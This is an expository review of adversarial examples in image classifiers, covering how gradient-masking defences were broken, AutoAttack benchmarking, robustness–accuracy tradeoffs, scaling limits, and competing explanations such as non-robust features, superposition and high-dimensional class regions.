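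Some early defences benefited from this weakness in the measurement, usually without their designers realizing it. For example, a defence might round every colour value before passing the image to the network. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient with respect to the original image is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples may still exist.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on hiding or distorting gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. When a defence contained a step like rounding, they ran it normally in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. When a defence made random changes to the image, they averaged the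 gradient over many random draws.

These failures led to demand for a standard test. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands them all. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and differ in their loss functions. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image at random and uses only the network's outputs, so hiding the gradients does not stop it. When Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, the published accuracy was often more than 10 points too high, a result that *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts.

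AutoAttack remained the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it and fixes the dataset, norm and budget so that results are comparable. RobustBench restricts entries to keep out defences that merely disable gradient attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one defence, because a defence could be tuned to withstand AutoAttack and nothing else.

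AutoAttack is too strong for comparing networks trained without adversarial examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it pushed nearly all of them below 10% accuracy, and used weaker attacks for that reason. The paper also cites criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In the ResNet-18 comparison, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by almost 10 points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described a simple model in which some such loss is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

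- One reliable feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The reliable feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

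Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to reverse the sign of x₁, but enough to move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The classifier that averages the weak features falls from 99.87% accuracy to 0.13%, while one that uses only x₁ stays at 95%. The weak features are called *non-robust features* because they predict the label on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse them.

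No cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. Take an attacked example with label +1 and x₁ = +1. Its weak features now follow the same distribution as those of an ordinary example with label −1 whose reliable feature happens to be wrong. Nothing distinguishes the two, so a classifier that gets the ordinary example right gets the attacked one wrong. Such exceptions make up only 5% of ordinary data, but the attacked examples that resemble them make up 95% of attacked data. It follows that a classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary data has a robust accuracy of at most

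δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data would not help, since this limit applies to every possible classifier. But the limit depends on the reliable feature, x₁, sometimes being wrong. If p were 1, a classifier could use x₁ alone and be perfectly accurate both on ordinary data and under attack.

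Researchers disagree about whether photographs are like this model. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured distances between images of different classes in several standard collections, including CIFAR-10. Images of different classes were more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart, so the balls around them don't overlap, and some function classifies all the images accurately and robustly. The result doesn't show that training would find such a function or that it would do well on new images.

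In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) object instead to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer throughout the ball even if the label probabilities change within it. The model of Tsipras and colleagues can illustrate the objection. An unattacked example with the same features as the attacked one would almost certainly have the label −1. The accurate classifier therefore gives the most probable answer, which counts as an error only because the attacked example keeps its original label of +1.

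Experiments show that robust models are less accurate than ordinary models on unperturbed images, though the gap has been shrinking. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Only two robust models beat their counterparts, both by less than half a point. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but exact matches alone still showed gaps of 4 to 14 points.

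The average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on ordinary images rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. At least some of the earlier loss of accuracy was therefore due to the models and training methods of the time. Better training can also raise ordinary and robust accuracy together. *Generalist++* (2025) increased the ordinary accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 64.0% to 65.5%, and its robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Its ordinary accuracy was still about 10 points below what ResNet-50 achieves with ordinary training.

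A popular training method called TRADES lets developers choose the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. It combines the ordinary loss with a penalty for giving different answers on the original and perturbed images, and multiplies the penalty by a number β. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β for a vision transformer, which applies the transformer architecture to images. A larger β puts more weight on robustness, but raising it from 2 to 6 lowered both ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 95.2% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy, from 71.2% to 70.7%.

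### How far scale helps

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a long way from Mądry and colleagues' 46%, largely through bigger networks and artificial training images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set out to measure how much further this could go. They trained image networks called WideResNets in eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings of differing quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, of which the simplest form is

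loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other terms are constants estimated from the experiments, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Lower-quality images raise both B and E.

According to the formulas, the best earlier network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this with a network of 79 million parameters that used the same amount of computation and was about one point more accurate under AutoAttack. With more computation, they reached 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record for robust accuracy.

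The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect training images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. These predictions extrapolate by a factor of many millions from one family of networks and one kind of training, so a better architecture or method could change them.

Since then, the record has risen only slightly on CIFAR-10 but much more on ImageNet. The table gives the leading results, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

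| Dataset | Source | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | Amini and colleagues | 78.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% |

When Bunzel surveyed RobustBench in July 2026, Amini and colleagues' networks were still at the top, and the newest entry there dated from 2024. Their method takes an adversarially trained network and replaces internal values close to their average with that average. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network from 73.71% to 75.28%.

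This operation also hides gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the gain could be an artefact of the test. To check, they designed an adaptive attack on a ResNet-18. The method had raised that network's accuracy under 50-step PGD from 51.6% to 53.9%, and the adaptive attack lowered it only to 53.6%. Most of the gain survived this attack, but they did not report the same check for the record-holding networks.

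AdvXL, the ImageNet result at the bottom of the table, is about nine points ahead of the leader on RobustBench but does not appear at the top of that leaderboard. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained this network of about a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. The ordinary accuracy in the table comes from the code repository of their group, UCSC-VLAA. Although the training used only ℓ∞ perturbations, the network also beat earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points under ℓ₂ attacks and 13 points under ℓ₁ attacks.

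### When the attacked image no longer fits its label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that no network could reach 100% accuracy on attacked images because some of the images no longer matched their labels. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these 2,629 images and then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions.

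The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people who labeled it gave the original label, or if one of them gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. Some showed no clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, for instance because the attack had made a horse look like another animal.

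If people had classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks. The agreement is suggestive, but it depends on that assumption and on the answers of three members of the research team. The attack also targeted the network, and one aimed at people might have lowered their accuracy further.

If the perturbation has turned a horse into something that people also see as a deer, the answer "deer" is not evidence that the network learned the wrong function. Excluding all such invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 images that fooled it were still recognizable by the researchers' rule, so most of its errors under attack were genuine.

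## Three explanations of adversarial examples

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One explanation is that ordinary photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, and networks learn to use them. Another is that a network represents more features than it has room for, so the features interfere with one another. A more recent proposal is that a network assigns each class such a large region of the input space that every image lies close to every class's region.

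### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the non-robust features that appeared in Tsipras and colleagues' model. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

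E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is *non-robust* if an attacker can make this correlation negative:

E[ min over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + r) ] < 0

The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model meet both conditions. The reliable feature meets only the first, because the attacker can lower its correlation with the label only from 0.90 to 0.84.

Ordinary training favours any feature that predicts the label, even a fragile one. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a network that relies on fragile features has learned something true about the data, and an adversarial attack exploits those features.

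### Training on labels that look wrong

If this is right, the perturbation in an adversarial example should contain information about the class it imitates. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and used PGD to find a small perturbation (at most 0.5 in ℓ₂) that made the network give that class as its answer.
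3. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "frog".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unperturbed images with their correct labels.

They did this in two ways. In one, they chose the target class at random for each image. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was relabeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and fish. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images.

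| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The results with the next class in the list are lower, but they are stronger evidence of what the network learned. In that dataset, the visible shapes are always paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from them would call ordinary dogs frogs. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test images and the next class in the list for only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the shapes.

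When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed. The new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of the images and the next class for 65.5%. This fits their explanation, because perturbations made with a network that makes little use of non-robust features can't add many of them to an image.

They also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as the training image. A new network trained on the adjusted images, without adversarial training, was 85.4% accurate on ordinary images and 48.2% accurate under ℓ₂ attacks with a budget of 0.25. A network trained normally on the original images was 4.5% accurate under the same attacks. At least part of the vulnerability therefore depends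 on the data rather than the training algorithm.

Later work also reports non-robust features in medical images (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, 2026). *Natural Jammers* (2026) argues that these features can also make ordinary networks misclassify unaltered photographs that robust networks classify correctly.

### Leaked cues and copied networks

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several responses to the relabelling experiment, together with replies from its designers.

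In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) noted that a perturbation towards "frog" might add a faint visible feature, such as a frog's typical colours. When the target classes are random, the original images are unrelated to their new labels, so even a faint feature would help a network to learn. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so leakage explains some of the 63.3% in the original experiment, possibly more than a linear classifier can detect. When the target was the next class in the list, it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

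In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, to about 63% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unperturbed images, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, was 49.7% accurate on ordinary test images. Wallace also used a network that could read handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these pictures with those labels then read real digits with 91% accuracy.

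Wallace's explanation is *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another from its answers. Even wrong answers contain information about the network that gave them. If a network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse in a green field "frog", and a second network can learn the same association from that mistake. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that the second network learns something from the first. But they argued that it must learn features that work on ordinary images, since otherwise it would do badly on those images.

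Wallace's result shows that networks can also learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations. If any set of outputs from a trained network were enough to copy it, the relabelling experiment would be little evidence of what the perturbations contain. Another response in the same discussion tested whether any set is enough.

### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack to fool one network and no others. Besides the target network f, it uses ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ that differ from f only in their random starting weights. The attack searches near an image x with label y for an x′ that minimizes

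L(f(x′), target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x′), y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the right class. Any pattern that all the networks associate with the target class would raise the second term, so the search avoids it. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with the next class in the list as the target and perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255.

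| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attacks that also fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the relabelled images: correct answers on ordinary images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: answers that match the next class in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled its target network almost every time, but a new network trained on the relabelled images learned only to give the visible shapes the wrong names. These adversarial examples are errors of one particular network rather than patterns in the data. They are also evidence against the simplest form of the distillation argument, because the target network's answers matched the labels of nearly all these images too, yet the new network did not copy the target.

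As the PGD column shows, the new network in this replication learned more about visible shapes (40.4%) than about the perturbations (23.7%) even from ordinary PGD images. Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite with their smaller ℓ₂ perturbations. When Nakkiran used ℓ₂ perturbations of up to 2.5, the corresponding figures were 27.3% and 33.2%. How much a network relies on non-robust features therefore depends on the attack used to create the images.

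Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each image was almost entirely black or white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran then trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them. Perturbations of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, but with more training it became fragile because it bent its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

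In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020) found several wrong labels in two real datasets, CIFAR and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave theoretical and experimental evidence that wrong labels contribute to adversarial vulnerability, but removing them was not enough to make networks robust.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so correcting a network's errors would not get rid of the problem. They also saw support for their view in Nakkiran's examples, which did not fool other networks. Ilyas and colleagues had found that PGD attacks on the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend, since networks also learned nothing from them.

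### What counts as a feature?

Some of the disagreement is about the definition of non-robust features. Nakkiran called it vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that agrees with it on all the data but changes abruptly just outside the data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gave a related construction, adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one. The sum meets the definition, although only its robust part predicts anything.

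Goh's mixtures cannot explain the results of the relabelling experiment. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on the relabelled images would fail on ordinary ones. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express, as Engstrom and colleagues acknowledged.

Another objection is that patterns of this kind may be useful only for assigning labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on each version in four ways. One used labels. The other three did not, and had the network match altered copies of an image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. They then tested how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what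 each network had learned. In the worst of the four cases, networks trained on robust features kept 79% of the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images, but those trained on non-robust features kept only 31%.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning. This makes the features look less like general properties of the objects in the pictures, though it doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues' narrower claim that they predict labels. The study also weakens the evidence from the adjusted images, because networks trained on them showed only limited robustness under AutoAttack and almost none when they learned without labels.

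### How overlapping features add up

The relabelling experiment concerns what is in the data, and leaves open how a network represents it. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that the values in a layer, h, are a sum of directions, with one direction for each feature:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Here vᵢ is the direction for feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more than n features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. This usually works because only a few features are present in any one input.

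The cost is interference. When the network measures how strongly a target feature t is present, it gets

vₜ · h = aₜ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vₜ), summed over all the other features i

On ordinary inputs the sum is small, and the network can cancel it by subtracting a constant, but an attacker can make it large. Suppose 80 features each overlap the target by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Together they add 80 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8 to the target, while raising the target feature itself by 0.1 would add only 0.1. Tiny changes to many pixels add up in the same way in a linear classifier. With superposition, the overlaps determine which changes to make, and the features involved may have nothing to do with the target. This could be why adversarial perturbations look like noise.

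### Superposition in small networks and in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. They began with a small network that receives 100 features, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In this setting they knew all the features and could measure superposition exactly. They could also control it, because the network packs in more features when each one is present less often. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present between 10% and 100% of the time, and attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. The more features a network packed into its 20 units, the more vulnerable it generally was. But vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs that pointed in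 opposite directions, possibly because raising one feature of such a pair pushes the other below zero, and the ReLU then removes the error.

Gorton and Lewis next trained similar networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. So in these small networks, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the pattern of overlaps seems to matter too.

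Gorton and Lewis looked for evidence in a realistic network, using versions of ResNet18 that had received different strengths of adversarial training on ImageNet. Nobody knows the full list of features in such a network, so they trained *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a layer's values from a few features out of a long list. With the same number of features active, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many overlapping features at once. The one-step attack, FGSM, raised it only to 128.

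This doesn't establish that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition directly in a real network. They could only change the network's robustness and look for an effect on superposition, so a third factor could be responsible for the vulnerability. The autoencoder's error is also an indirect measure of superposition. They could think of no other reason for the error to fall, but adversarial training might, for example, make a layer's values vary in fewer directions. Such values would probably be easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlapped.

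### Forcing a network to share space

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to a direct experiment by making one layer of a network too narrow. In their first, artificial task, the input contained a list of numbers for each class, and the correct class was the one with the largest total, so they could calculate the correct answer even after a perturbation. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples, but attacks succeeded when it had fewer.

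The overlaps also predicted which perturbations PGD would find. If Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions that the network uses to recognize classes j and k, the best ℓ₂ perturbation for turning j into k is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the directions are identical.

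The same theory would explain why attacks transfer between networks. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. When this layer squeezed CIFAR-10's ten classes into two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted well how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target (a correlation of 0.89). For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability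 but not necessary for it. They measured how overlaps shape attacks in the image classifiers, but did not establish that removing the overlaps would make such a network robust.

### Which features does adversarial training remove?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis but divided its 100 features into two groups in advance: 30 "robust" features with values up to 6, and 70 "non-robust" features with values up to 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity tested, adversarial training made the network stop representing exactly the 70 non-robust features. At two of those levels, the network still represented all 100 features after ordinary training. A network that represents fewer features doesn't have to overlap them as much, which would explain why adversarial training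 reduces superposition.

The experiment's settings help explain the exact match. Elimadi set the attack budget at a tenth of the average length of an input, and the large features account for nearly all of that length. The published settings imply a budget more than four times the largest value a small feature could have. An attack could therefore overwhelm any of the 70 small features, while ignoring them reduced the network's accuracy very little. The small features were also non-robust only because they were small, since the task was to reconstruct numbers, not predict labels. The experiment shows how the two explanations could fit together, but nobody has yet shown that adversarial training selects features this way in an image classifier.

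### Regions that fill the input space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the learned function from outside, across the whole space of possible images. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class c as the set of all inputs that it assigns to the class with high confidence:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

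D is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Each sample from this set starts as an image of random noise and is repeatedly adjusted to raise the network's confidence in the class until that confidence passes 90%.

They then measure in how many directions the sampled images vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the independent directions, the effective dimension is

d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

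This equals 1 if all the variation is along one direction, and 3,072 if the variation is spread equally over all of them. For an ordinary WideResNet with 94.8% accuracy, d was about 3,060. For the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class it was about 10, and another estimate, based on distances between neighbouring images, was about 20. For a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, d was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

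CLIP, which learns from captioned images rather than from a fixed list of classes, gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues also searched for images that CLIP would match with a meaningless string of letters. The region they found had as many dimensions as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both regions looked like noise.

### From dimension to distance

If a class region extends in nearly every direction, any image should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise by treating the region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the D-dimensional space. For two random points with values between 0 and 1, the squared difference in each coordinate averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no thickness in D − d directions, so moving around within it can't reduce the distance along any of these. The expected squared distance from a random image to the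 ellipsoid is therefore approximately

(D − d)/6 + ( max{0, √(d/6) − R} )²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, and the second term applies when the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. For D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional region and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. With the radii Salvatore and colleagues chose, the full squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

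However, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and an attack with the usual ℓ∞ budget can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74. The calculation explains why distance falls as dimension rises, but it doesn't by itself predict that an attack within the budget will succeed.

Salvatore and colleagues therefore tested the trend on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench. The more robust networks had class regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust. As the number of dimensions fell, the squared distance from random noise to the region rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs were slightly smaller and followed the same pattern.

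None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its class regions, so here again the direction of cause is uncertain, and low dimension could be a result of robustness rather than a source of it. The sampling method makes this more likely. If a tiny change to any noise image is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, every search will stop close to its starting point. The samples will then vary in almost as many directions as the noise they came from, and the measured dimension will be near 3,072. High dimension may therefore partly be another measurement of the short distances it is supposed to explain.

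The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 to 20 describes the photographs in a dataset, and people also recognize cats in drawings, in false colours and through heavy noise. The images that a person would confidently call a cat must be more varied than the photographs, though they would surely not include the featureless noise that ordinary networks confidently classify as cats.

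### Can the explanations be combined?

The explanations describe different things, so all of them could be partly right. Photographs may contain many faint patterns that predict labels. If a network represents as many of them as it can, their representations will have to overlap, and an attacker can then move almost any image into the region of almost any class. Adversarial training would reverse this by making the network ignore faint patterns. The network would then assign high confidence only to images with a large, visible pattern, so those images would have more in common and vary in fewer directions. Salvatore and colleagues doubt this last step, arguing that reliance on non-robust features can't alone explain why the whole class region loses so many dimensions.

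The accounts conflict when each is proposed as the main cause. Nakkiran's attack shows that some adversarial examples do not depend on patterns that other networks share. Superposition could explain these, since a perturbation that exploits the way features overlap in one network should fail on a network where they overlap differently. For the relabelling experiment, Gorton and Lewis propose that attacks activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves. The black and white images are harder for them to explain, because the task requires only overall brightness, and the network became fragile only as it fitted the wrong labels.

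To tell whether non-robust features or superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, an experiment has to change one without the other, but most experiments on real images change both. Removing fragile patterns from the training images also leaves fewer features to store, and adversarial training changes the features, their overlaps and the class regions. A better test would keep the data fixed and prevent features from overlapping in any layer, while checking that the network still used the fragile patterns. If non-robust features are the main cause, the network should remain vulnerable. If superposition is the main cause, the network should become much more robust, because in Stevinson and colleagues' account the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on which features it overlaps with.

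A developer could test the class-region explanation by training a network to give low confidence on noise, without adversarial training, until its class regions had far fewer dimensions. If the network's robust accuracy on photographs then rose, that would support Salvatore and colleagues' claim that high dimension is a cause of adversarial examples. If robust accuracy stayed near zero, the high dimension of ordinary networks' class regions would look more like a symptom.

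## Whether adversarially trained networks classify images as people do

After adversarial training, a network usually gives the same answer to a photograph and to slightly altered copies of it, as a person would. When an attack on such a network does succeed, people sometimes see the same wrong class in the altered image. Several experiments suggest that these networks may have learned to recognize objects much as people do, but others find large disagreements between networks and people on images further from the training photographs.

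### Gradients that look like objects

A picture of the loss gradient shows which pixels most affect a network's answer. For an ordinary network, this picture looks much like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that after adversarial training, the gradient follows edges and other features that matter to people. Researchers call such gradients *perceptually aligned*.

An experimenter can also change an image over many gradient steps to raise the score of a chosen class, much like a PGD attack with a far larger budget. With an ordinary network, the result is usually a grainy version of the starting image, but with an adversarially trained one it looks like the chosen class. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) used this method to generate pictures, fill in missing parts and increase the resolution of small images with a network trained only to classify.

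The effect also appears without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of an image. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training networks directly to have aligned gradients made them more robust. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that training a network so that its gradients match the edges in an image gives 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training.

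Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the data manifold, the surface on which realistic images lie. At any image, the gradient g has a part g_on that points along the surface and a part g_off at right angles to it. A small perturbation r changes the network's output by about g · r. If r is random noise, then the part of the noise that leaves the surface accounts for this share of the average squared change:

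‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

The same fraction measures how far the gradient points away from the surface, so if a network hardly reacts to unrealistic changes, its gradient must be close to a realistic change. Robust training favours this outcome because a network has to react to some realistic changes to tell classes apart, but can ignore unrealistic ones without losing accuracy on its training images.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 by Srinivas and colleagues, the gradients were most lifelike at intermediate levels of robustness. At higher levels, the networks began to ignore realistic changes as well, and both their accuracy and the quality of their gradients fell. A lifelike gradient is thus evidence that a network ignores unrealistic changes near a given photograph, but it does not show where the network's border between classes lies among realistic images.

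### Images that match a network's internal activity

Another way to compare networks with people is to find out which differences a network ignores. In the study of perception, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks:

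1. They gave a network a photograph and recorded the values in one of its layers.
2. They started a new image from random noise.
3. They changed its pixels by gradient descent, keeping the weights fixed, until it produced nearly the same values in that layer.
4. They accepted the image only if the match was far closer than between random pairs of photographs and the network put both images in the same class.

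The layers after the chosen one depend on its values, so they respond to the two images in almost the same way. If the network ignores only differences that don't matter to people, people should recognize the same object in both images.

Feather and colleagues asked participants to sort metamers into 16 categories. For ten networks without adversarial training, metamers from early layers were easy to recognize, but those from the last layers often looked like noise, and participants did little better than chance. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable in all five image networks they tested first. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Even with adversarial training, metamers from late layers remained harder to recognize than photographs.

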